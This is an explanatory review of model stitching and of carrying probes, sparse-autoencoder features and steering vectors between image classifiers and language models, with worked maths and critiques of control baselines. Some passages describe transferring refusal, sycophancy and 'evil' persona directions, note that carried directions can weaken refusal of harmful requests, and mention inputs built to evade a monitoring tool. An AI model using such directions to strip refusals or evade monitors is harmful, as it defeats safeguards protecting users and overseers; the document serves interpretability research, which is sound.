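They then compared pairs of networks known to use different information, including the previous section's pair, in which the sender relied on coloured pixels. With ordinary stitching, agreement mostly changed smoothly between the levels of the two original networks as the stitch moved deeper. Direct matching often broke this pattern at earlier layers for the pair with different clues, but agreement was high again at deep layers. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement dropped more sharply for pairs expected to differ. The researchers found similar trends in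 ResNet-18, VGG-16 and two sizes of vision transformer, and on both CIFAR-10 and a 100-class selection from ImageNet.

Generated inputs also made the stitch less likely to exploit coloured pixels that neither network had learned to use. Stitches trained by direct matching or functional latent alignment largely stopped using them, those trained on the receiver's outputs still used them but much less, and those trained on labels used them as before. The improvement probably occurs because the pixels still reveal the label but no longer reliably predict the receiver's response, so using them helps the stitch less.

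There is a trade-off in how closely the stitch must follow the receiver. Requiring a match at the stitch leaves the least room for new clues but may miss a useful correspondence. Requiring only the same outputs finds more correspondences but leaves more room for invented ones. Functional latent alignment usually falls between the two, but it isn't always the best compromise. On the smaller transformer, for example, direct matching was much better at avoiding unfamiliar clues.

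### Robust and ordinary networks

Another comparison uses networks trained to resist *adversarial* changes, which are small changes to a picture's pixels chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. Adversarial training includes such pictures in the training data, which pushes the network to ignore changes that an ordinary network responds to.

In the 2025 experiments, the ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified about 94% of clean pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. The robust networks, trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked pictures, classified about 85% of clean pictures and 41% of attacked ones correctly. Athanasiadis and colleagues then trained stitches on attacked pictures. Task-loss matching could join two ordinary networks into one that resisted attacks well, although neither had any resistance alone. With direct matching or functional latent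 alignment, the joined network had some resistance only if at least one of the two original networks did.

This is strong evidence against using task-loss matching to compare robustness, because the correct result is known. The joined network's resistance must have come from training the stitch, so it can't be a property the two networks shared.

The 2026 version compared robust and ordinary networks using generated inputs. On both CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet selection, the two kinds of network appeared less alike under invariance-aware stitching than under ordinary stitching. Pairs of robust networks had the highest agreement, a pattern that ordinary stitching did not show. This is consistent with adversarial training leading networks to ignore similar things. It might also partly reflect robust networks' steadier behaviour on strange inputs, which would make a robust receiver's responses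 easier for any stitch to reproduce.

The results also depended on the training objective. On ResNets with an ordinary receiver, stitches trained on the receiver's outputs gave erratic results when fitted only on attacked pictures, while functional latent alignment remained stable. On the smaller transformer, training on the outputs was stable and generally gave higher agreement.

### Costs and false alarms

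A low score on a stricter test doesn't always mean two networks differ in a way that matters. Direct matching can penalise harmless differences, as the cat example showed. Balogh and Jelasity also found very low similarity between late layers of the same ImageNet network, especially in transformers. They suggest that small networks may form brittle representations when the task is too hard for them, or that late representations vary in too few directions to match well.

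Invariance-aware stitching has a different weakness. Its generated inputs start as noise, and nothing in the procedure makes them look like natural pictures. A receiver may respond strangely to such an input simply because it was not trained on anything like it. Two networks could therefore fail the test even if they respond to the same patterns in every realistic picture. This failure might not matter for a monitoring tool that will only receive ordinary inputs, but it would matter more if someone could construct unusual inputs to evade the tool.

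The generated inputs also vary in quality. On the ImageNet selection, Athanasiadis and colleagues found that inputs generated from early or middle layers noticeably lost some of the original pictures' class information. They argue that this can't explain their main results, because agreement generally fell with depth instead of dipping at those layers. In the larger transformer, a stitch trained on the receiver's outputs failed to join a network to itself, although a map that changed nothing would have worked, so a low score from that combination is not informative.

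The tests also require a lot of computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so taking 200 steps per picture at each of nine stitch positions requires 90 million updates for a single sender. Athanasiadis and colleagues turned off the usual random cropping and flipping of training pictures because generating a new input for every variant would have been impractical. Balogh and Jelasity computed about 40,000 stitches and used more than a year and a half of processor time on a mixture of graphics cards.

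Both groups tested only image classifiers, most of them small. Their results don't show that the methods would work on language models, whose inputs are sequences of discrete tokens that can't be adjusted as smoothly as pixels.

| Variant | What the map must do | Known failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | Reproduce the receiver's representation at the stitch | Right answers from abnormal activations; pairings that come only from the labels |
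| Functional latent alignment | Stay close to the receiver's representation at the stitch and at every later layer before the classifier | Robustness that neither network has, with a smaller penalty for harmless differences |
| Invariance-aware stitching | Reproduce the receiver's response to inputs that look the same to the sender, then agree with it on ordinary pictures | Networks that rely on different clues; clues that only the stitch has learned to use |

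## Carrying features, probes and steering vectors between language models

The stitching experiments so far mostly used image classifiers, where a map can succeed by moving the representations of a few clusters of pictures to the right places. With language models, researchers can fit the map on millions of tokens of ordinary text, without class labels. They can then use it to carry a single direction from one model to another and check whether the direction still works in the second model.

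### Two rules for moving a direction

To fit a map between models A and B, researchers run the same text through both and record the residual stream at one layer of each. If the models share a tokenizer, every token gives a matched pair of vectors, a and b. Direct matching on these pairs fits one affine map from a to b, M(A→B)a + c, and another from b to a, M(B→A)b + c′.

Adding a steering vector v to a moves the mapped point by

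[M(A→B)(a + v) + c] − [M(A→B)a + c] = M(A→B)v

so B's version of the steering vector is M(A→B)v.

A probe with direction w reports the concept when w·a exceeds a threshold t. To use the probe on B, one first maps b back into A's space:

w · (M(B→A)b + c′) > t

Rearranging gives (M(B→A)ᵀw) · b > t − w·c′, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. B's version of the probe is therefore M(B→A)ᵀw, with threshold t − w·c′.

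The two rules can map the same direction in A to different directions in B. Suppose M(A→B) = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and M(B→A) is its exact inverse. The direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) as a steering vector and (0.5, 2) as a probe. These two vectors are about 62 degrees apart.

Using the wrong rule changes a probe's scores. In A, the probe (1, 1) gives the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) the same score, 4. In B, these inputs become (6, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). The correctly carried probe still scores both at 4, but the wrong rule produces the probe (2, 0.5), which scores them at 12.25 and 4.75. The two rules agree for every direction only if the map is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling.

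### Paired maps in three model families

Chen and colleagues fitted maps in both directions for three pairs of models, each pair from a single family with a shared tokenizer. They chose a layer in the smaller model, then picked the layer in the larger one whose activations correlated best with that layer's. They used 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, each up to 512 tokens long (128 for the Gemma models). Even for the Gemma maps, this gave about 23 million tokens, or roughly 10,000 equations for every unknown number in the map. Gabriel and colleagues' largest maps, by contrast, had 16 unknowns for every equation.

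Two maps fitted separately, one in each direction, don't usually undo each other. For example, if two one-dimensional variables a and b have a correlation of 0.8, mapping a to b and back with the best map in each direction shrinks every deviation of a from its average to 64% of its size. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the two maps together and added a penalty for failing to return a vector to where it started.

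To test the maps, they used them as stitches and measured the cross-entropy of next-token prediction on new text (lower is better):

| Models A and B | A alone | B alone | A → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' and conclude that models trained on the same data share features despite different sizes. They also suggest that the smaller model limits the joined model's performance. This fits the stitch from GPT-2 small to medium, which predicts almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small. But in the other five cases the joined model is clearly worse than both originals, so the map itself must lose something. The stitch from Gemma 2B to 9B typically gives the correct next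 token about 2.5 times less probability than the 9B model does.

Mapping the smaller model's activations to the larger model's space and back raised the cross-entropy by less than 1% in all three pairs. However, this round trip doesn't run any of the larger model's layers, and training directly penalized errors in it. The result shows that the larger space can represent the smaller model's vectors, but it doesn't show that the larger model uses them.

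### Moving the weights of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE feature's encoder direction works like a probe and its decoder direction like a steering vector, so carrying an SAE from A to B uses the rules for both. The transfer multiplies every encoder direction by M(B→A)ᵀ and every decoder direction by M(A→B). The maps' offsets change only the SAE's constant terms. The result is an ordinary SAE for B that works without model A or a separate map.

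Without further training, the carried SAEs reconstructed the larger models' activations poorly. For Gemma, the original SAE left 21% of the variance in the small model's activations unexplained, while the carried version left 42% unexplained in the large model. The figure rose from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% for Pythia. One reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the carried SAE can detect and write features in only as many dimensions as the smaller model has, which for Gemma is 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584.

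The carried SAE was more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from random values, including the computation for fitting the map, which was about 1% of a full SAE training run. The carried features also rotated less during training than randomly initialized ones, which suggests that many were already close to their final directions. Results for the GPT-2 pair were similar.

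These savings are for someone who already has an SAE for the smaller model. Chen and colleagues estimate that training one takes about two thirds as much compute as training the larger model's SAE. If someone needed both and the savings held for full-length runs, the total compute would fall by about 18–30%. For small SAEs, fitting the map can take more compute than it saves. The carried SAE also passes on features that never activate, because the training recipe omitted the usual correction for them.

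### Probes and response language

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they trained a probe on the few SAE features in the smaller model whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then used the carried features to classify text from the larger model's activations.

In both the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, the unchanged probe was usually much more accurate than probes on random features, except on tasks about programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same carried features fixed these failures and brought accuracy close to that achieved with the larger model's own SAE. The features evidently contained the information, but the old probe no longer weighted it correctly. A probe trained directly on Pythia-70M's residual stream also worked about as well on Pythia-160M as one trained on Pythia-160M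 itself.

In the steering test, Chen and colleagues tried to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in another language. They used the proceedings of the European Parliament, subtracting a model's average activation on English text from its average on a parallel translation. They transferred this direction to the other model but set its strength from that model's own activations on text in the target language, so the method still required running some examples through the receiving model. They then counted how many of 163 responses were in the target language, compared with almost none without steering.

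| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, carried from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, carried from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Estonian | 36% | 0% | 28% | 1% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 69% | 60% |
| Average of all 20 | 32% | 22% | 54% | 29% |

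Researchers usually judge a carried vector by its *recovery*, the share of the effect of the receiver's own vector that it reproduces. Recovery is near 100% for German and near zero for Czech and Estonian. The French and Italian rows show a weakness of the measure. The 9B model can clearly be steered into French, so its own vector must have reached only 9% because its direction or strength was badly chosen. Chen and colleagues cap recovery at 100%, which makes French look like a perfect transfer even though the comparison failed.

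This also inflates the carried vectors' average for the 9B model. French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, where the model's own vectors barely worked, account for more than half of the carried vectors' total. Over the other 16 languages, the carried vectors average 13% and the model's own vectors average 37%.

Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the text used to fit the map. The map may be inaccurate in directions that are rarely active on that text. If so, the failure for Estonian is weak evidence that the two models represent Estonian differently. The steering tests compared carried vectors with no steering and with the receiver's own vectors, but not with a random direction. A random direction seems unlikely to produce fluent German, so a general disturbance probably doesn't explain the successes.

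Chen and colleagues had less success carrying vectors for following formatting instructions between the chat versions of the Gemma models. Some carried vectors worked as well as the receiving model's own, but none worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that the markers separating turns in a conversation caused problems, because the steering vectors came from the end of the prompt, just after such markers, and the map had not been fitted on these markers. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so the original vectors were probably noisy.

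### Which features survive the map

A carried SAE can be used to test which kinds of feature transfer. For every token in a text, Chen and colleagues multiplied a feature's activation by how strongly its decoder direction favours the actual next token. They did this for the original feature in the smaller model and the carried one in the larger model, then correlated the two sets of values. A high correlation means that the two features activate in similar places and favour the actual next token to a similar degree.

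One study compared features that follow a sentence's structure with features that follow its meaning. A language model rewrote each test sentence five times, keeping the structure and changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature for the last comma in a list would activate on both versions, so it counts as structural, while a feature for food would activate only on the original and counts as semantic.

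In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings, which would explain the pattern. But the semantic group consists of every feature that failed the test for structure, so it may also contain features that activate erratically. The correlation is also only an indirect measure of what a feature does.

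A few features have known functions that can be checked more directly. GPT-2 small has two "entropy features", which have large norms and point mostly in directions that the model's final layer barely uses when it scores the next token. Both kept these properties when carried to GPT-2 medium. Another feature affects how much a later attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, attends to the first token. The carried version had the same effect on one head in GPT-2 medium but the opposite effect on another, which Chen and colleagues couldn't explain.

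### A map that needs no text

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map without running either model. A language model has an output embedding for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores each candidate next token by the dot product of that token's embedding with the final residual vector. Lee and colleagues took the embeddings of 100,000 tokens from two models with the same tokenizer and fitted a linear map between the two sets by least squares. They then applied this map to steering vectors from the middle of the network.

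Lee and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 3 models, including sycophancy, willingness to be corrected, preference for immediate reward, and refusing to answer. The models chose between two answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and they measured how the probability of that answer changed with steering strength. In most cases, vectors from the 1B and 3B models affected the 8B model much as its own vectors did. In the GPT-2 family, they subtracted toxicity vectors while the models continued 1,199 prompts known to produce toxic text. Vectors taken from another model usually reduced toxicity about as much as a model's own.

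The words closest to a transferred vector also made sense. For the preference for immediate reward, the 8B model's vector was closest to words such as "simpler" and "shorter". After transfer to the 3B model, the closest words included "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

It is a little surprising that this works, because output embeddings read from the residual stream and so follow the probe rule. In the earlier example, where the residual vectors are related by diag(2, 0.5), a map fitted on output embeddings would send (1, 1) to (0.5, 2), which is wrong for a steering vector. The mismatch disappears if the models' spaces differ only by a rotation and uniform scaling, and Lee and colleagues have evidence for something close to this. In each model, they computed the similarity between the output embeddings of every pair among 20,000 tokens. These similarities correlated strongly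 between models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but weakly within Gemma 2, which they left out of the steering experiments.

The Llama experiment compared the transferred vector with the receiver's own vector at a range of strengths, including zero. The GPT-2 experiment compared it with the receiver's own vector and with no steering. Neither experiment included a random direction, which matters more here than for response language because almost any strong disturbance could change a choice between two answers or make text less toxic by making it less coherent.

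### Small models steering larger ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map links any two models that have the same tokenizer and training data. They suppose that there is a large common set of features and that each model keeps a compressed version of it. If two models activate the same features to the same degree, their activations are linearly related, provided the compression hasn't lost anything needed to map one model's activations to the other's.

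They mainly tested maps from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, fitted on ten million tokens of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. For the chat versions, they mixed in conversations between people and chatbots. They chose layers at similar relative depths and computed steering vectors by subtracting average activations, as Chen and colleagues did.

Chen and colleagues drop the map's offset, while Bello and colleagues add it to the carried vector. By the derivation above, the offset should cancel. Suppose the map's matrix is diag(2, 0.5) and its offset is (0, 3). The steering vector (1, 1) should become (2, 0.5), and its opposite should become (−2, −0.5). With the offset added, they become (2, 3.5) and (−2, 2.5), which are no longer opposites. Adding the offset shifts every carried vector by the same amount, whatever concept it represents, and the harm depends on the offset's size relative to the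 mapped vector.

Bello and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first comes from comparing existing SAEs for the two models, each with 16,384 features. They looked for a linear map from the decoder directions of the 9B model's SAE to those of the 2B model's, and the map they found had a total error of about 114, much less than for random matrices. They call this strong evidence that the feature spaces are linearly related.

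This result is probably no evidence at all. SAE training usually fixes each decoder direction at length 1. If it did so here, the 2B model's directions have a total squared length of 16,384. The map has 3,584 free parameters for each output dimension, enough to fit about 3,584 of that total even if the two sets of directions were unrelated, which would leave an error of √12,800, or about 113. A result near chance is also expected because separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one would match feature 500 in the other only by coincidence. The comparison with random matrices is fair only if their rows also had length 1.

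The steering experiments are more relevant. Vectors for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and speaking French affected the 9B model after transfer from the 2B model. Bello and colleagues also used multiple-choice tasks to measure how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer over the other, with its own steering vector and with the one transferred from the 2B model. The two sets of preferences were highly correlated across questions and had a small average difference on most tasks. The paper reports similar agreement for a vector that affects refusals.

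A high correlation is weaker evidence here than it sounds, because both measurements come from the same model answering the same questions. If neither vector had any effect, the correlation would be perfect and the difference zero. A vector for an unrelated behaviour would have been a useful baseline.

Bello and colleagues also contrast their method with that of Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map, fitted it on the data that produced their steering vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Fitting on that data should make transfer easier, since that data contains the relevant contrast, but it also makes success weaker evidence of a general correspondence. The poor affine results suggest that the successes within the Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama families may not extend to every pair of models.

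### A persona vector carried from Llama to Qwen

Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so their tokens don't pair up. One tokenizer might encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended short windows of tokens in both models until the windows covered the same text, then paired the activations. They collected 100 million such pairs from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, half from web pages and half from conversations.

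They used these pairs to train a *crosscoder*, a kind of SAE with one list of features for both models. Each feature has a separate decoder direction in each model, so the list matches directions in one model to directions in the other. An ordinary crosscoder tends to treat features as shared, because every feature can help reconstruct both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for one model or the other to make differences easier to find.

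To carry a steering vector from Llama to Qwen, they follow three steps:

1. Find the shared features whose Llama directions are most similar to the vector.
2. Look up the same features' directions in Qwen.
3. Average those directions, giving more weight to the features that were more similar to the original vector.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this with "persona vectors" for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour, which they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. None of the three closely matched any single feature. The sycophancy vector's highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.38, so its closest feature accounted for only about 14% of its squared length. The translation therefore had to combine several features. The translated vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original did in Llama. They illustrate this with sample replies,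 which show that the transfer can work but not how reliably.

They also used an affine stitch to look for features that don't transfer. They mapped a feature's direction from one model to the other, steered both models, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the effects were. It often rated the effects as entirely different for features that the crosscoder had reserved for one model. These included a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism.

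Jiralerspong and Bricken consider a failed transfer strong evidence that a feature belongs to only one model. The response-language results suggest more caution, because a concept that is rare in the fitting text can fail to transfer even if both models have it. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic tests, where they knew which concepts were shared, reserving features found more of the real differences but generally also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

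### One dictionary for four models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to four base models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with one to two billion parameters. They paired the models' activations at four million positions in English educational web pages, and trained an encoder and a decoder for each model, all using the same list of 32,768 features.

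At each position, the dictionary normally uses all four models to select 128 features. In half of the training steps, it uses only one model, chosen at random, so that it can later work with any single model. Training rewards features that reconstruct both a model's own activations and those of the other three. With each model used alone, the dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did.

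Ognev and colleagues tested whether the features were really shared by checking whether the models select the same ones, activate them to similar degrees, and whether the features have the same meaning in each model. In the comparison below, each model selects its features independently. The baseline pairs the most closely correlated features from separately trained SAEs.

| Measure (median over features) | Shared dictionary | Separate SAEs, paired afterwards |
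|---|---|---|
| Positions that two models share among a feature's 50 strongest | 31.5 | 13.5 |
| Correlation of activation strengths between models | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Of the 128 features chosen for a given token, an average of 59 were the same in all four models, against about 3 expected by chance. To check whether features meant the same thing in each model, the researchers described 90 of them from each model's strongest examples, without seeing the descriptions for the other models. For 88 of the 90, all four descriptions named the same concept. The selection of these 90 favoured features that were widely used and well correlated across models. In a broader sample of 100 features, only 11% of pairings between a feature's description and a model met the researchers' standard for clarity. Separate SAEs did no better, at 4–10%.

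Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts reached a correlation of only 0.77 when paired in the same way. Separate SAEs can therefore differ even when the underlying model is the same, so the 0.43 for different models probably understates what those models have in common.

Training directly rewards the first two kinds of agreement. To address this objection, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and fitted a new encoder and decoder for a model that had not been used to train it. The agreement was about as high as for the original four. This shows that the dictionary isn't limited to the models it was trained on, but the test isn't fully independent because the new encoder also learns to fit the features selected for the other models. Agreement in meaning is better evidence because training did not reward it. The dictionary also worked on Wikipedia text, where the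 median correlation was 0.72.

The same pressure makes the dictionary a poor tool for finding differences between models. A search among features that seemed to belong to a single model found only 24 to which the other models barely responded. This count doesn't measure how much the four models differ, because the dictionary is less likely to include concepts that help reconstruct only one model's activations.

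### The shared dictionary against an affine stitch

Ognev and colleagues also fitted an affine map between the raw residual streams of each pair of models, using 1.7 million positions. These maps explained 61% of the variance in the receiver's activations on average. Encoding the sender's activations with the shared dictionary and decoding them for the receiver explained 73%, and did better than the affine maps in all 12 combinations of sender and receiver.

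The comparison is not quite even, because the dictionary's score sets the scale at each token from the size of the receiver's own encoded vector, which is not available to the affine map. In an earlier version of the experiment, using a fixed scale instead lowered the dictionary's score by about 6 percentage points, or half the gap. The dictionary also keeps only a few features and sets the rest to zero, which is nonlinear, so it can express relations that no affine map can. Its advantage suggests that some of what the models share is not affine, but the extra flexibility makes a good fit less informative.

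In a stricter test, the features came from the sender alone, with one fixed scale for each pair of models. The researchers decoded the result into the receiver's space and ran the receiver's later layers on it, which makes the dictionary a kind of stitch. They scored predictions on a scale from 0%, no better than replacing every activation with the average, to 100%, as good as the intact receiver. The joined models scored 94% on average, close to the 95–97% that receivers scored with their own encoded activations. However, the joined models' full probability distributions differed from the intact receiver's about twice as much as when the receiver used its own encoding.

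Steering with shared features produced related effects in all four models. For each of 12 features, Ognev and colleagues added each model's own direction for that feature while the model generated text. At the strength of a typical strong activation, the share of texts showing the concept rose by 16–22 percentage points with little loss of coherence. At twice that strength, it rose by 30–42 points with a noticeable loss. With random features of equal strength, the share stayed within 4 points of the unsteered level, so the effect depended on the feature's direction and not just on the size of the disturbance. Features for broad topics such as geology steered well, but features that detected particular words, such as the names of months, never did.

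## Control directions and the data used to fit the map

Several of the transfers in the previous section lacked a *control direction*, which is a direction that is unrelated to the concept but goes through the same procedure. A transferred direction is evidence of a shared concept only if it has an effect that an unrelated direction of the same size lacks.

Researchers faced this problem earlier with probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) created a control task by giving each word a random label and training probes to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising words, so its accuracy shows how much a probe of that kind can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed judging a probe by how much better it does on the real task than on the control task.

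### Random, orthogonal and mapped-random controls

For steering vectors, the simplest control is a random direction in the receiver, scaled to the same length as the carried vector. It shows the effect of a disturbance of that size.

An orthogonal control is a random direction with any component along a reference direction, such as the receiver's own direction for the concept, removed. Removing that component usually changes little, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are already almost perpendicular. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

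A mapped-random control starts as a random direction in the sender and goes through the map. It is needed because a map can push its outputs toward certain directions whatever the input. Suppose the map is diag(10, 1), which stretches the first axis tenfold. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in the sender, but the map turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only about 11 degrees apart. If the receiver is sensitive along its first axis, both will have a strong effect, even if only one is related to the concept. Random directions drawn in the receiver would not reveal this because they don't go through the map.

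### When random directions also work

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) tested carried directions on four models with one to three billion parameters. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. Syed fine-tuned all four models this way, gave them 115 prompts, most of them unrelated to programming, and counted the replies that contained code or referred to insecure coding.

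For each model, the direction was the difference between the average final-layer activations of the fine-tuned and original versions. Subtracting a model's own direction lowered the count by 21 to 51 replies. In three models, no control produced half of this reduction. In Gemma, the random control reached half on one draw but not on three others.

Syed then carried the directions between models using *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in the map. Six of the 12 ordered pairs showed a clear reduction, of 13 to 46 replies. In all six, a random direction of equal length achieved at least half that reduction, and in five an orthogonal direction did too. Syed concludes that the carried directions influence behaviour but are not specific to misalignment. Syed describes the controls as performing comparably, but the paper's table shows only whether each control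 achieved at least half the reduction, so some may have been considerably weaker than the carried direction.

The length of the carried vectors may be part of the explanation. When Syed steered Llama with Llama's own direction, random directions of equal length changed the count by at most two replies. When Syed steered it with Qwen's direction at the same layer, random directions of equal length removed at least 23 replies. The receiver was the same in both cases, so the carried vector, and therefore its control, was most likely longer. Syed does not appear to have rescaled carried vectors to the length of the receiver's own. The maps were also poorly determined, because Syed fitted matrices with millions of entries on only the 115 test prompts.

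Agarwal (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report that Agarwal's steering transfers between architectures worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. They point out that studies like these do not establish what makes a transfer succeed.

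### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues ran the most thorough test with control directions. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a ridge regression map for each of the 110 ordered pairs. They fitted the maps to the representations of each prompt's last token, after scaling each representation to length 1.

They carried three tools:

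- The *refusal direction* is the difference between a model's average representations of 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests, which they tested on 64 new ones.
- The *correctness direction* is the average difference between the representations of correct and incorrect answers to 50 labelled questions. It ranks the possible answers to multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.
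- The *sentiment probe* is the difference between the average representations of 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. It classifies 500 others.

All three are differences between averages, so the rule for steering vectors carries them to the receiver. Armstrong and colleagues then calculated recovery as

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

where E₀ is the result without the tool, E_native the result with the receiver's own tool, and E_carried the result with the carried one. At one steering strength, for example, the receivers refused on average 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 66% with their own direction and 45% with a carried one. These averages give a recovery of 43/64, or 67%.

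The researchers left out receivers whose own direction had little effect, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. For example, Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, so they used it only as a sender for refusal. For each remaining receiver, they used the lowest strength at which its own direction made it refuse half of the harmless prompts.

They varied the data used to fit the map. The general data consisted of 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including arithmetic, law and programming. The task prompts were unlabelled examples of the kind of text each tool works on: harmful and harmless instructions, questions with candidate answers, or reviews. The task prompts did not overlap with the prompts used to build or test the tools.

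| Data used to fit the map | Refusal, recovery | ARC, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| General and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Arithmetic only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| *Control:* mapped random direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
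| *Control:* random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The receivers' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, and guessing would score 50%. The values for ARC are large and negative because E₀ is the accuracy a model reaches by choosing the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. A random direction ranks the answers more or less arbitrarily, so its accuracy is much lower than E₀.

Unlike in Syed's study, the controls had almost no effect on refusal. The general map's average of 54% is therefore good evidence of a specific correspondence, although results for individual receivers ranged from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B. The general map's result for ARC is much weaker, with a 95% interval from −23% to 46%.

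With task prompts, the family and size of the models hardly affected recovery for refusal. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama with 101% recovery, and the two smallest receivers, both below the size at which Agarwal saw transfer get worse, reached 97% and 102%. Size still mattered for ARC, where recovery ranged from −25% to 89% for the two smallest senders but was at least 86% for every sender with 2.6 billion parameters or more. Carried directions could also reduce refusal of harmful requests, but anyone with the access this requires could find such a direction in the receiver itself.

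Ratios measured at a single steering strength can mislead. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effect of the same steering vectors in ordinary chat and in tool-using agents. In all five cases that allowed a comparison, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Pinto notes that Agarwal's win rates also came from a chosen strength. Armstrong and colleagues checked for this problem by combining results over all the strengths they tried in one run. Recovery was 67% with the general map, 95% with task prompts, and at most 2% for the controls. The differences between the maps remain, but the carried direction no longer seems to outperform the receiver's own.

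### How the fitting data limit a carried direction

The arithmetic map fails because its data vary little along the directions the tools use. Armstrong and colleagues make this precise with a *coverage score*. Take the principal axes of the sender's representations of the fitting data, and let vᵢ be the total squared variation along axis i. Ridge regression with penalty λ then keeps a fraction

kᵢ = vᵢ / (vᵢ + λ)

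of whatever lies along that axis. If the data vary a lot compared with the penalty, kᵢ is close to 1. If they don't vary at all, it is 0. For a tool with components δᵢ along these axes, the coverage score is

c = √(Σ (kᵢδᵢ)²) / √(Σ δᵢ²)

so it is roughly the share of the tool's length that survives. Calculating it requires no labels from the receiver.

The proposition assumes that the two models correspond linearly, apart from random noise, on both the fitting prompts and the prompts that define the tool. Let A be the matrix of this true correspondence. On average over the noise, the angle θ between the carried tool and the receiver's own then satisfies

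sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖. Here ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any direction, so κ is 1 if A stretches the tool as much as any other direction, and larger if it stretches the tool less.

Suppose the tool is (0.8, 0.6), the fitting data preserve 99% of the first axis and none of the second, and A is the identity, so the two models use the same coordinates. The map turns the tool into (0.792, 0). The coverage score is 0.79, and the carried tool lies about 37 degrees from the receiver's own tool, (0.8, 0.6), which is within the bound of just under 38 degrees. Lengthening the carried vector would not reduce the angle, because its second component is zero.

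The angle depends on κ as well as coverage. If the receiver represented the first axis at half the scale, its own tool would be (0.4, 0.6) and the carried one (0.396, 0). The coverage score would still be 0.79, but the angle would increase to about 56 degrees because κ would rise from 1 to about 1.39. The proposition guarantees nothing when κ√(1 − c²) is 1 or more.

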